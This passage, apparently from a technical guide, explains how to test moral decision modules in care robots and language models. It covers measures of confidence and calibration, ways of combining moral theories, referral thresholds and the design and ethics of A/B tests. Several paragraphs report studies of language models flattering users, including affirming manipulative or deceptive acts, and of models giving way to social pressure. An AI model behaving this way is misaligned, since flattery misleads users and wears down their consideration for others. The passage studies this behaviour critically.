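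Copying the split in people's judgments still has some merit. If the same 37% of people are in the minority on case after case, a module that always follows the majority gives their view no influence. It also never gives the kidney to patients of the less popular kind, however narrow the majority. Freedman's second kidney system drew a new set of weights whenever a pair joined the pool, which gave both the minority view and these patients some chance.

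But copying a distribution also copies things that nobody endorses. In the easy kidney pairs, up to 0.8% of answers went to the patient almost everyone else rejected, and many of these were probably slips. A module that reproduced them would deny a kidney to the obvious candidate in up to 1 of every 125 such cases. In the controversial pairs, it would reproduce people's hesitation as well as their convictions. If a hospital wants a lottery for close cases, it can hold one openly, with odds that someone has defended, instead of taking the odds from a survey.

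A language model that gives moral advice can also describe more than one view in a single reply. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes repeated queries, whereas most users ask once. A model with a perfect score could tell one daughter that hiding her mother's tablets is acceptable and the next that it isn't, without telling either that people disagree.

A choice can be important even when people waver over it. Boerstler and colleagues observe that a person who switches between two patients may be indifferent between them, but that the patients still care who gets the kidney.

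## What does it mean for a module to be confident in a moral verdict?

It would help a nurse to know when the care robot's verdict is a close one. But if its screen reads "Notify the doctor (90% confident)", the nurse can't tell what the 90% refers to, because designers and testers use "confidence" for at least four different quantities.

### Four quantities with one name

For a single refusal, the four could have very different values:

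| What "confidence" measures | Value in this case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the module repeats its verdict | 100% of runs say "notify the doctor" | Run the case again |
| The share of people it expects to agree | 60% of nurses | Ask a sample of nurses |
| Its probability for a disputed fact | 90% that the tablet is heart medicine | Read the label, and do so for many cases |
| Its credence in the moral view behind the verdict | 55% that her welfare is what matters most | No observation settles it |

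Consistency across repeated runs is the easiest kind of confidence to check, but the nurse learns the least from it. A weighted sum returns the same verdict on every run, so it would be 100% confident in this sense even with a margin of 0.06.

The verdict can change with how sure the robot is of a fact, even if every weight stays the same. Notifying the doctor (option A) leads by 0.06 if the patient refused her medicine, and accepting the refusal (option B) leads by 0.24 if she refused a vitamin tablet. If the robot is 90% sure that the tablet is medicine, A's expected lead is 0.9 × 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.03, so the verdict is A. If it is only 70% sure, A's expected lead is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.24 = −0.03, so the verdict is B.

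A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A credence in a moral view expresses moral uncertainty, which would remain even if everyone knew all the facts about the patient and her tablets. A tester can check that the credences add up to 1, but has no outcome to compare them with. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, takes the credences as fixed in advance, for instance by the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. *Accounting for Context* (2026) treats them as a proxy for the share of a group that supports each theory. A survey can check that share, but finding that 60% of nurses are utilitarians wouldn't show that utilitarianism is 60% likely to be true.

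With a language model, the tester also has to choose how to measure confidence. The usual options are counting verdicts over repeated runs, looking at the probability the model gives each answer, or asking it how sure it is. On questions with right answers, the resulting figure can be informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's answer probabilities, after a statistical adjustment, closely tracked its error rate (correlation −0.97) and predicted when it would decline to answer.

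### Scoring a stated probability

A module is calibrated when its stated confidence in an outcome matches how often that outcome occurs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the usual version, in which about 80% of the decisions made with 80% confidence should be correct. For moral verdicts, the tester can measure how often the module agrees with a randomly chosen nurse instead of how often it is correct.

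Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and how often people agree with the verdict. The tester groups cases by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its group. Suppose the robot assigns 90% confidence to 60 refusals, and nurses agree with 48 of them (80%). It assigns 60% confidence to another 40, and nurses agree with 26 (65%). The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

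A module can have no calibration error and still be useless. If nurses would call the doctor in 70% of refusals, a robot that always recommends notifying the doctor, with 70% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, even though it treats heart medicine and vitamin tablets alike. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions of every difficulty and found a calibration error of 0.00 for a method that reported 50% confidence each time.

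A module can't get a good Brier score or log loss as easily this way. The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened). Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose 60% of people approve of an act, and the tester scores the module against one person drawn at random. If the module gives approval a probability of 0.9, its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, and its expected log loss is −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.98.

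| The module says | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | infinite |

Reporting 0.6 gives the module its best expected score on both measures. If it reports q, its expected Brier score is 0.24 + (q − 0.6)², where the 0.24 comes from disagreement among people and the rest from the module's error. Log loss penalizes a module that claims certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does.

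These scores reward a module for predicting people's verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are right. If 60% of people approve of hiding tablets in the patient's soup, the module gets its best average score by outputting 0.6, even if hiding them is wrong. The scores also depend on the reference standard. If the tester marks against the majority's verdict instead of one person's, the outcome is always "approve", and a module that outputs 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is better than the 0.16 for one that outputs 0.6.

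Normalised entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. For k possible verdicts with probabilities p₁ to p_k, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ divided by ln k. It runs from 0, when one verdict has all the probability, to 1, when all are equally likely. A 90–10 split between two verdicts gives 0.47 and a 60–40 split gives 0.97. If the tester had allowed five verdicts and people used only two of them, the same 60–40 split would give 0.42, so a report of normalised entropy has to state k. Entropy also does not depend on which verdict is more likely, so a module that predicts 60% will disapprove has the same entropy as a public of whom 60% approve.

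Russo and colleagues calculated the normalised entropy of the values that people and models cited in their reasons, and found averages of 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. This entropy is a fifth measure that one might take for confidence, although a judge can cite many values and still be sure of the verdict.

### Are models unsure where people are divided?

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) tested 28 language models on clear-cut and ambiguous scenarios. Most models were highly uncertain about the ambiguous ones, but most of those from OpenAI and Anthropic were confident about both. Sauter and Schirmer took their dilemmas from the ambiguous set and found that later models were more decisive. On the unedited dilemmas, 19 of their 22 models leaned towards keeping the moral rule, and most companies' newer models leaned further that way than their older ones. A developer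 may want a model to keep to the rules, but the model's probabilities then reflect that policy and poorly predict how people would divide.

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models 9,000 crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine framework. Each dilemma isolated one difference, such as young against old or more lives against fewer. They measured confidence as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the preferred answer, so a model that is 60% confident in the ordinary sense scores 0.04.

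Confidence varied more between models than between kinds of dilemma. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are unsure whether a car should swerve or stay on course, while most models were about equally confident on both questions. For these models, a high confidence score therefore depends more on which model the tester is using than on the case.

Kwon and colleagues then made the models less certain by randomly switching off 5% or 10% of the connections in the part of the network called attention while the models answered. At 10%, 24 of the 32 models in their results table moved closer to people's average preferences. They conclude that reducing models' confidence in moral dilemmas could improve alignment with people.

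Their own entropy analysis makes me-too certainty an unlikely explanation, because it separates uncertainty about a single case from variation between cases. Suppose a model answers "1" with probability 0.9 in one dilemma and 0.1 in another. Its average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but its average entropy within a dilemma is only 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the dilemma. A model that answered "1" with probability 0.9 in both dilemmas would be just as confident in each, but its mutual information would be zero. In the experiment, mutual information rose while the average entropy within a dilemma hardly changed, so the models' verdicts depended more on the case, but the models were about as sure of each verdict as before.

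A more direct approach is to train the model to output a confidence that reflects how divided people are. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, which are matters of judgement but not moral verdicts. The model gives a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The first phase of training gives more weight to texts annotators agree on when the model learns the label, and to texts they disagree on when it learns the reasons, which mention what people might disagree about. In the second phase, part of the reward is 1 minus the gap between the split implied by the model's confidence and the annotators' actual split. If annotators divide 60–40 and the model gives the majority's label with a confidence of 0.9, the gap is 0.3 and this part of the reward is 0.7.

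The results for Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on offensive posts were:

| Training | Accuracy against the majority | Average gap from the annotators' split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 27 points |
| Majority labels only | 81.7% | 20 points |
| Labels, reasons and confidence | 80.4% | 17 points |
| The full method | 83.6% | 16 points |

A model can become more accurate while getting worse at judging how much people disagree. On sarcasm, showing the untrained model two examples raised its accuracy from 49% to 56% but widened the gap from 42 points to 45. The full method reduced that gap to 15 points, but a model trained on sentiment and then tested on sarcasm still had a gap of 30. Care-robot designers would therefore probably need data on how people disagree about refusals, rather than cheaper data on rude posts.

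Only five annotators rated each offensive post, which limits how small the gap can get. If 60% of all people would call a post offensive, a model that outputs exactly 0.6 will differ from the share among five annotators by 17 points on average. Part of the remaining 16-point gap is probably due to chance.

### Confidence that ignores the verdict

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that a language model's stated confidence is sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence for this sensitivity, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They reworded the instruction in ten ways, kept the question fixed, and compared the confidence figures wherever the answers meant the same. Stated confidence typically varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the two data sets in their main results. But the changes in wording were small, such as "answer the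 question" and "provide an answer to the question", so larger ones might still change the figure.

They found a bigger problem when they sampled ten answers to the same question. Answers with different meanings can't all be right, so confidence should differ between them. But stated confidence differed only 0.03 to 0.07 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Even for the most responsive methods, this gap was only 0.21 on one data set and 0.25 on the other. Methods that used the question alone did worst because they don't consider the answer, yet some of them were well calibrated.

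Testers can use this test on moral verdicts because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. They can show the care robot's module the same refusal twice, once with the verdict "notify the doctor" and once with "accept the refusal", and record its confidence each time. If it reports 90% for both, its confidence doesn't depend on the verdict, unless the figure means that 90% of nurses would find either option acceptable. In that case, the screen should show that this is what the figure means.

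High confidence doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its verdict under pressure either. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) measured how often models gave way to nudges such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think. When their initial confidence was above 90%, models gave way 41.2% of the time on moral questions and 19.3% of the time on factual ones. The comparison was exploratory, used six models and was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

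### What the figure does to its reader

People also change their moral judgements when they see how others judged. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from the forum *Am I the Asshole?*. Participants gave a verdict and their confidence in it, saw a summary of the forum's opinion, and then answered again. The summary varied at random, showing how the forum had divided (controversy), what share of commenters on each side sounded certain (group certainty), or both. A control group saw neither, and nobody saw any arguments.

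| What participants saw | Changed their verdict or became less confident | Became more confident, among those who could |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Group certainty | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

When the controversy display showed participants that they were in the minority, they weakened their position in 27.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% when it showed they were in the majority. When participants saw only how certain each side was, 18.5% weakened their position if their own side appeared less certain than the other, compared with 5.3% if it appeared at least as certain.

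When both were shown, participants still tended to weaken less if the people who agreed with them were more certain, but the certainty of opponents had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that confident allies may help minorities resist pressure. The evidence for this is thin. Minority participants weakened in 18.1% of cases when their side was at least as certain as the other and in 20.3% when it was less certain, but the difference was not statistically significant.

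The experiment can't show whether any of these changes was an improvement, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating either popularity or certainty as a sign of moral correctness. But the experiment does suggest that the figure on the robot's screen could change what the nurse thinks. "60% of nurses would call" and "90% confident" might well shift her opinion in different directions, even if both came from the same module and neither gave her a new reason.

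### Adding up moral theories

If a designer is unsure which moral view is correct, the module can take several into account. The best-known proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory scores every option by how much reason there is to choose it, and the module multiplies each score by the credence in that theory and adds up the results:

EC(a) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness that theory i assigns to option a. The numbers below are invented:

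| Theory | Credence | A: notify the doctor | B: accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare matters most | 0.60 | 8 | 3 |
| Autonomy matters most | 0.40 | 2 | 9 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 5.6 | 5.4 |

The verdict is A. If the credence in the welfare theory drops to 0.55, A scores 5.3 and B scores 5.7, so the verdict changes to B. The options tie at a credence of 7/12, or about 0.58. The arithmetic is the same as for a weighted sum, so a tester can vary the credences in all the ways already described for weights, but can't check whether 0.60 or 0.55 is the better credence.

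A worse difficulty is that the scores have to be on a common scale. Suppose the autonomy theory's supporters multiply all its scores by ten. This changes neither its ranking of the options nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them. But with credences of 0.60 and 0.40, A now scores 12.8 and B scores 37.8, and A wins only if the credence in the welfare theory is above 93%. Neither theory specifies how many units of welfare equal one unit of autonomy. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) distinguishes theories whose scores are comparable with one another, theories whose scores are not, and theories that provide no scores and only rank the options.

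Even with a common scale, a theory can dominate if it assigns enormous stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) makes this its main objection to expected choiceworthiness. Suppose a third theory treats overriding a refusal as monstrous and gives A a score of −1,000. A credence of 1% in that theory takes 10 points off A, which is more than A's entire score, so a designer would have to follow the theory even while thinking it almost certainly false.

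*Accounting for Context* proposes adjusting credences to the situation. In one of its scenarios, a robot with limited resources can't apply utilitarianism reliably, so the paper argues that the theory's influence shouldn't depend only on its support among people. That is sensible advice about what the robot should do, but the robot's inability to predict consequences is uncertainty about facts, not evidence against utilitarianism. Calling the adjusted number a credence mixes that uncertainty with confidence in the theory, and a tester needs to keep the two separate.

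### Letting the theories vote

Borda voting, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, can combine the rankings of theories as well as those of voters. It uses only rankings, so scores don't have to be compared across theories, and it weights each theory's points by the credence in that theory. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, A gets 0.55 points, B gets 0.45, and A wins. B had the higher expected choiceworthiness at those credences because the autonomy theory scores the options further apart. Borda voting ignores the size of that difference, so a fanatical theory can't dominate the result.

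However, the result can depend on how finely the designers divide the options. Suppose they add a third option, accepting the refusal with a printed leaflet, which both theories rank just below B. The welfare theory now ranks the options A, B, leaflet, and the autonomy theory ranks them B, leaflet, A. A gets 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 points and B gets 0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.45. Adding the leaflet option, which neither theory ranks first, therefore makes the robot accept the refusal.

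Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a study from Delft University of Technology, tried Borda voting on the choices of 51,122 Moral Machine respondents who had completed all 13 dilemmas. They wrote six principles as simple rules:

- save the most lives, counting animals;
- save the most human lives;
- save the most years of human life, taking children as 10 years old, adults as 35, older people as 60, and life expectancy as 85;
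- sacrifice the car's passengers before pedestrians;
- do the same, but stay on course if the choice is between pedestrians;
- save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

A respondent's credence in a principle depended on how often their choices followed it. Kuilman and colleagues then filled a simulated parliament of 100 members in proportion to either one respondent's credences or the average across all respondents. The parliament decided each dilemma by majority vote, by Borda voting, or by a rule called My Favourite Theory, under which the largest group decides alone. The researchers counted how many of the six principles each decision respected and how many it violated.

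Borda voting seemed to do better on average, but Kuilman and colleagues decline to claim that it is significantly better, because the comparison depends on how they wrote the principles and which ones they left out. They omitted virtue ethics, for example, because they found no good way to turn it into a rule. The large standard deviation, about 1 principle for every method, does not itself rule out the claim, since it mostly reflects how varied the dilemmas were, and with so many responses the averages were very precise.

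The experiment was also a weak test of Borda voting, which is almost the same as a majority vote when there are only two options. Here it differed in that members whose principle didn't favour either option could give both 0 points, so its apparent advantage may come from letting them abstain. The credences are doubtful too, because someone who saves five people instead of one has acted in line with several of the principles at once and may believe in none of them.

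### When to refer a case to a person

A module can also decline to decide and refer the case to someone. The threshold for doing so should depend on what each outcome costs. Suppose the care robot's designers judge that interrupting a nurse costs 1, a needless call to the doctor costs 3 and a missed call costs 10. Let q be the probability that most nurses would call, with the majority as the reference standard. The expected costs are:

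- notify the doctor: 3(1 − q)
- accept the refusal: 10q
- refer to a nurse: 1

Notifying the doctor has the lowest expected loss when q is above 0.67, and accepting has the lowest when q is below 0.10. In between, the robot should refer the case to a nurse. If interrupting a nurse carried a loss of 3, the robot would never have a reason to do so, because the expected loss from notifying the doctor is never more than 3.

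The thresholds work only if q is calibrated. If the true q is 0.60, calling the doctor has an expected loss of 1.2, so the robot should refer. If it is overconfident and puts q at 0.90, it will call the doctor instead.

Referring hard cases makes the rest look better, so a tester has to report accuracy together with coverage, the share of cases the module answers. Suppose the tester runs 100 refusals at four thresholds:

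| The robot answers if its confidence is at least | Cases answered | Verdicts that match the nurses' majority | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 73 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 65 | 59 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 95% |

A manufacturer could advertise 95% accuracy without mentioning that nurses handled 60 of the 100 cases. The tester should also report what happened to the referred cases. At a threshold of 0.8, if an individual nurse matches the majority in 28 of the 35 referrals, the robot and nurse together get 87 cases right, six more than the robot alone. The tester should choose the threshold on separate cases to avoid leakage. If the 35 referrals include nearly every confused patient, the robot's 91% accuracy on the other 65 cases is almost no evidence of how it treats confused patients.

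A designer can't rely on a language model to refer cases unprompted. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models hardly ever expressed indecision between patients, and did so much less often than people, and warns that this can hide morally relevant uncertainty. The designer therefore has to set the threshold outside the model, using a tested measure.

The right response also depends on what the module is unsure about. If it doesn't know whether the tablet is medicine, it should read the label again. If its verdict changes from run to run, repeating the query will show how often, but an engineer has to find out why. If nurses are divided, passing the case to one of them won't make the verdict more accurate, since another nurse might have decided differently. But a nurse can ask the patient why she is refusing and take responsibility for what happens next.

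## What can an A/B test show about two versions of a module?

If nurses can override the care robot's decisions, its designers can count how often they do. Suppose the hospital replaces version 1 of the module with version 2 in January, and nurses override 8% of the robot's decisions that month, down from 10% in December. Version 2 may have caused the drop, but the hospital may also have hired less experienced nurses or admitted patients with simpler needs.

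An A/B test deals with these rival explanations by running both versions over the same period. Each time a patient refuses something, the robot picks a version at random, acts on that version's verdict and records whether a nurse overrides it. Because the choice is random, neither version will tend to get more confused patients or stricter nurses. If the override rates differ by more than chance can explain, the versions caused the difference.

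The test estimates the average effect of a version on one measured outcome. An average can hide a group for whom the new version is worse. Suppose 10% of patients are confused, and the new version lowers the override rate from 10% to 7% for the other patients but raises it from 10% to 17% for the confused ones. The overall rate still falls from 10% to 8% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 17%).

An A/B test alone does not show which version is morally better. To draw that conclusion, the tester must also assume, for example, that fewer overrides mean better verdicts, and random assignment does not support that assumption.

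### What to count

Every outcome that a hospital could plausibly measure can improve without the verdicts improving:

| Outcome | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Appeals by patients or families | People may not know that they can appeal, or may be too ill to try |
| Overrides by nurses | Busy nurses may let a bad verdict stand |
| Recorded harm | Hospitals record missed doses more reliably than they record disrespect |
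| Blind ratings by experts | Raters may reward a better explanation of the same verdict, or share a blind spot |
| Users' approval | People like a module that agrees with them |

Overrides depend on the nurses as well as the module. Suppose version 1 makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and nurses catch all of them, so the override rate is 10%. If version 2 makes 160 mistakes but its verdicts are worded so confidently that nurses catch only half, its rate is 8%. An A/B test would correctly show that version 2 reduces overrides, and a designer who took this as moral improvement would install the worse version. A panel that judged a random sample of decisions, without knowing which version made them, could detect the extra mistakes.

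Approval is probably the most tempting outcome to measure, because it is easy to collect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test that measured approval would have favoured that model, even though its flattery made people less inclined to behave considerately towards others.

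OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that A/B tests of an update to GPT-4o looked good because the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was off about its behaviour. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting the A/B tests and automated evaluations over these testers.

Measuring several outcomes helps, but it also makes a false positive more likely. If a tester checks five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the versions don't differ on any of them, at least one will show a "significant" difference 23% of the time. The tester should therefore choose the main outcome before the test starts.

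### How many decisions does the test need?

Suppose the true override rates are 10% and 8%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of decisions needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 decisions per version. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

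A smaller test can miss the effect or, worse, exaggerate it. With 500 decisions per version, the tester has only about a 20% chance of detecting the fall to 8%. The observed difference must reach about 3.5 percentage points to be significant, so any significant fall will exaggerate the true one by at least three quarters.

The formula holds only if the decisions are independent, and they are not if the same nurses make many of them. A nurse who dislikes the robot may override it all week, so her twentieth decision tells the tester little that the first few didn't. If each nurse works with only one version, the tester has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per nurse and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same nurse. With 20 decisions per nurse and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The test then needs about 6,250 decisions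 per version, or more than 300 nurses on each.

Letting every nurse work with both versions avoids most of this problem, since the tester can compare how the same nurse works with each. But a nurse who has just seen version 2 make a bad decision may start distrusting version 1 as well, which makes the difference between the versions harder to detect.

A test of this size is too small to compare how often two versions cause rare, grave harms. Suppose version 1 causes a death once in 10,000 decisions and version 2 halves that rate. Detecting the improvement would take about 470,000 decisions per version. With only 3,200, there is a 73% chance that version 1 causes no deaths. A version that causes no deaths in 3,200 decisions could still be killing one patient in every 1,100.

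An A/B test can also miss harms that appear slowly. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, which considers how medicine could borrow A/B testing from technology companies, notes that many medical trials need much longer follow-up than these companies' tests allow. For example, a patient whose refusal the robot overrode in January might stop telling the nurses about her symptoms in June, after a short test has ended.

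### Is it fair to the patients?

An A/B test of a moral decision module raises three ethical objections. The patients may not have agreed to take part. Two patients may refuse the same tablet for the same reason, and the robot will call the doctor about only one of them because they were randomly assigned to different versions. Some patients will also get a version that its designers suspect is worse.

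The usual reply is that releasing version 2 untested also exposes patients to it without their consent, and exposes all of them instead of half. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, describe how Pearson Education showed encouraging messages in its software to some students but not others, and was criticized when the media reported the experiment. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If the company had followed its instincts, it might have given everyone the messages without learning about this difference.

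Meyer and colleagues tested how people react to A/B tests in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about someone who gave everybody policy A, gave everybody policy B, or ran an experiment to compare them, then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one study, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. Printing them on the doctors' badges scored 3.93 and putting them on posters scored 4.35, but an experiment to compare the two scored 2.74.

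They found a similar pattern in eight of nine domains, including the design of autonomous vehicles, and among healthcare workers as well as the public. In the four experiments where they analysed participants' comments, 18% of those who read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked for consent there either.

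Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, object that this pattern can arise even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30%, but an experiment that gives each person one of the two at random is objectionable to 60%. The figures for autonomous vehicles fit this explanation. One policy drew objections from 11.5% of participants, the other from 19.0%, and the experiment from 28.0%, slightly less than the two policies' total of 30.5%.

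A fairer test compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of whichever policy they like less. In *Critical condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn did this for experiments by companies and found them no less acceptable than the worst policy they contained. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, then applied the stricter test to five of the original scenarios, with 1,955 new participants:

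| Scenario | Average rating of the policy each person liked less | Average rating of the A/B test | Ranked the test best | Ranked the test worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

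The aversion persisted in four scenarios but not for autonomous vehicles. Opinion was also more divided than the averages suggest, since most people ranked the drug experiment best of the three options.

Dietvorst and colleagues raised a further objection, which the stricter test does not answer. The experiment is the only case in which the hospital director has both badges and posters available and withholds one of them from each patient without giving a reason. People may be objecting to this unexplained withholding rather than to randomisation.

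Later replications have not settled the matter. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reports one direct replication and six with altered scenarios, covering 5,200 participants. He finds insufficient evidence of a general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the direct replication did reproduce the aversion, and that the other six changed too many details at once to show which ones mattered.

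In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople about medical and public-health experiments. Depending on the scenario, 28–57% rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, and 6–35% rated it above both. They also mention separate work in which people objected less, but still objected, when told that patients had consented. *Reply to Vogt et al* (2024) continued the debate by discussing what it means for a finding to generalise.

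The care robot works in a setting much like those where the aversion has been most persistent, so a hospital should expect complaints. But a survey can't show whether the complaints are justified. The reply about untested rollout is convincing when the hospital is going to install one of the versions anyway and has no good reason to prefer either. It fails if the hospital could keep version 1 while it gathers evidence in some other way. It also fails if the designers already think version 2 gives too little weight to autonomy, because no count of overrides would remove that worry, and they would be subjecting half the patients to a version they believe is wrong.

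The hospital could partly meet each objection, but each remedy has a drawback. It could ask patients for consent on admission and give version 1 to anyone who declines, but the results would describe only the patients who consented. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users usually don't know they are in an A/B test, and suggests asking for consent, or explaining the test afterwards, when the topic is sensitive. To avoid treating neighbouring patients differently, the hospital could assign each ward to a single version, but decisions on the same ward resemble one another, so the test would need more decisions.

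### Testing without acting on the verdict

A tester can learn a lot about version 2 before any patient is exposed to it. In silent running, version 1 stays in control while version 2 receives the same information and records a verdict that nobody sees. In replay, the tester runs both versions on stored records of past refusals. Both methods produce a verdict from each version on every case, so differences between patients can't distort the comparison.

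Only the cases where the versions differ can show which is better, because where they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose the tester replays 1,000 refusals and the versions give different verdicts on 60. A panel of nurses needs to review only these 60. Without knowing which version produced which verdict, the panel sides with version 2 on 40 and with version 1 on 20. If the versions were equally good by the panel's standard, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time. Version 2 matches the panel on 20 more of the 1,000 cases, a gain of two percentage points.

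A paired test, which runs both versions on the same cases, can need far fewer cases than an A/B test. Suppose version 1 matches the panel in 80% of refusals and version 2 in 82%. An A/B test would need about 6,000 decisions per version to detect that gain. If the versions differ on 6% of cases, a paired test needs only about 1,200 cases in total, and the panel has to judge only the 70 or so where the versions differ. With a language model, some of the differences will be noise, so the tester should also run version 1 twice on the same cases to estimate how much.

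Two versions of a module can agree on almost every case even though one has a serious fault. If version 2 differs from version 1 on only six cases in 1,000, but in all six it accepts a confused patient's refusal, that pattern is more important than the 99.4% agreement, so testers should read the cases where the versions differ as well as count them.

Neither method shows what would have happened if version 2 had been in charge. If version 1 called the doctor and version 2 would have accepted the refusal, the record contains only the consequences of the call. The nurses' recorded decisions are not a neutral standard either, because the nurses saw version 1's verdict before deciding. If version 2 would have asked the patient a question that version 1 never asked, the record does not contain the patient's answer.

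### A driving planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Researchers can carry out both versions' verdicts in a simulation and compare the consequences, as far as the simulation's model of the world is accurate. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a planner for automated cars in this way. The planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, but not on anyone's age or sex.

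Five principles govern how the planner treats these risks:

- **Bayes:** reduce the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality:** reduce the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- **Maximin:** reduce the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** count the risk to people less if they are responsible for creating it, for instance by breaking traffic rules.
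- **Maximum acceptable risk:** exclude any trajectory above a fixed level of risk unless there is no alternative.

The first four enter a weighted sum, and the planner prefers trajectories with a low total. When an acceptable trajectory is available, it also takes account of progress and comfort. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely or move further out towards oncoming traffic. These numbers are invented:

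| Trajectory | Risk to the car's passengers | Risk to the cyclist | Average risk | Difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Move further out | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.0325 | 0.005 |

A selfish planner, which counts only its own passengers' risk, passes closely, and so does one that follows the Bayes principle alone. If Bayes and equality have equal weights and nothing else differs, passing closely has a penalty of 0.030 + 0.040 = 0.070 and moving out has a penalty of 0.0375. The car therefore moves out, which slightly increases the total risk but shares it more equally.

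Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through the same 2,000 scenarios. The ethical planner used the principles, the selfish one minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard one ignored risk. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic and others were written to be dangerous. Most of the risks were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

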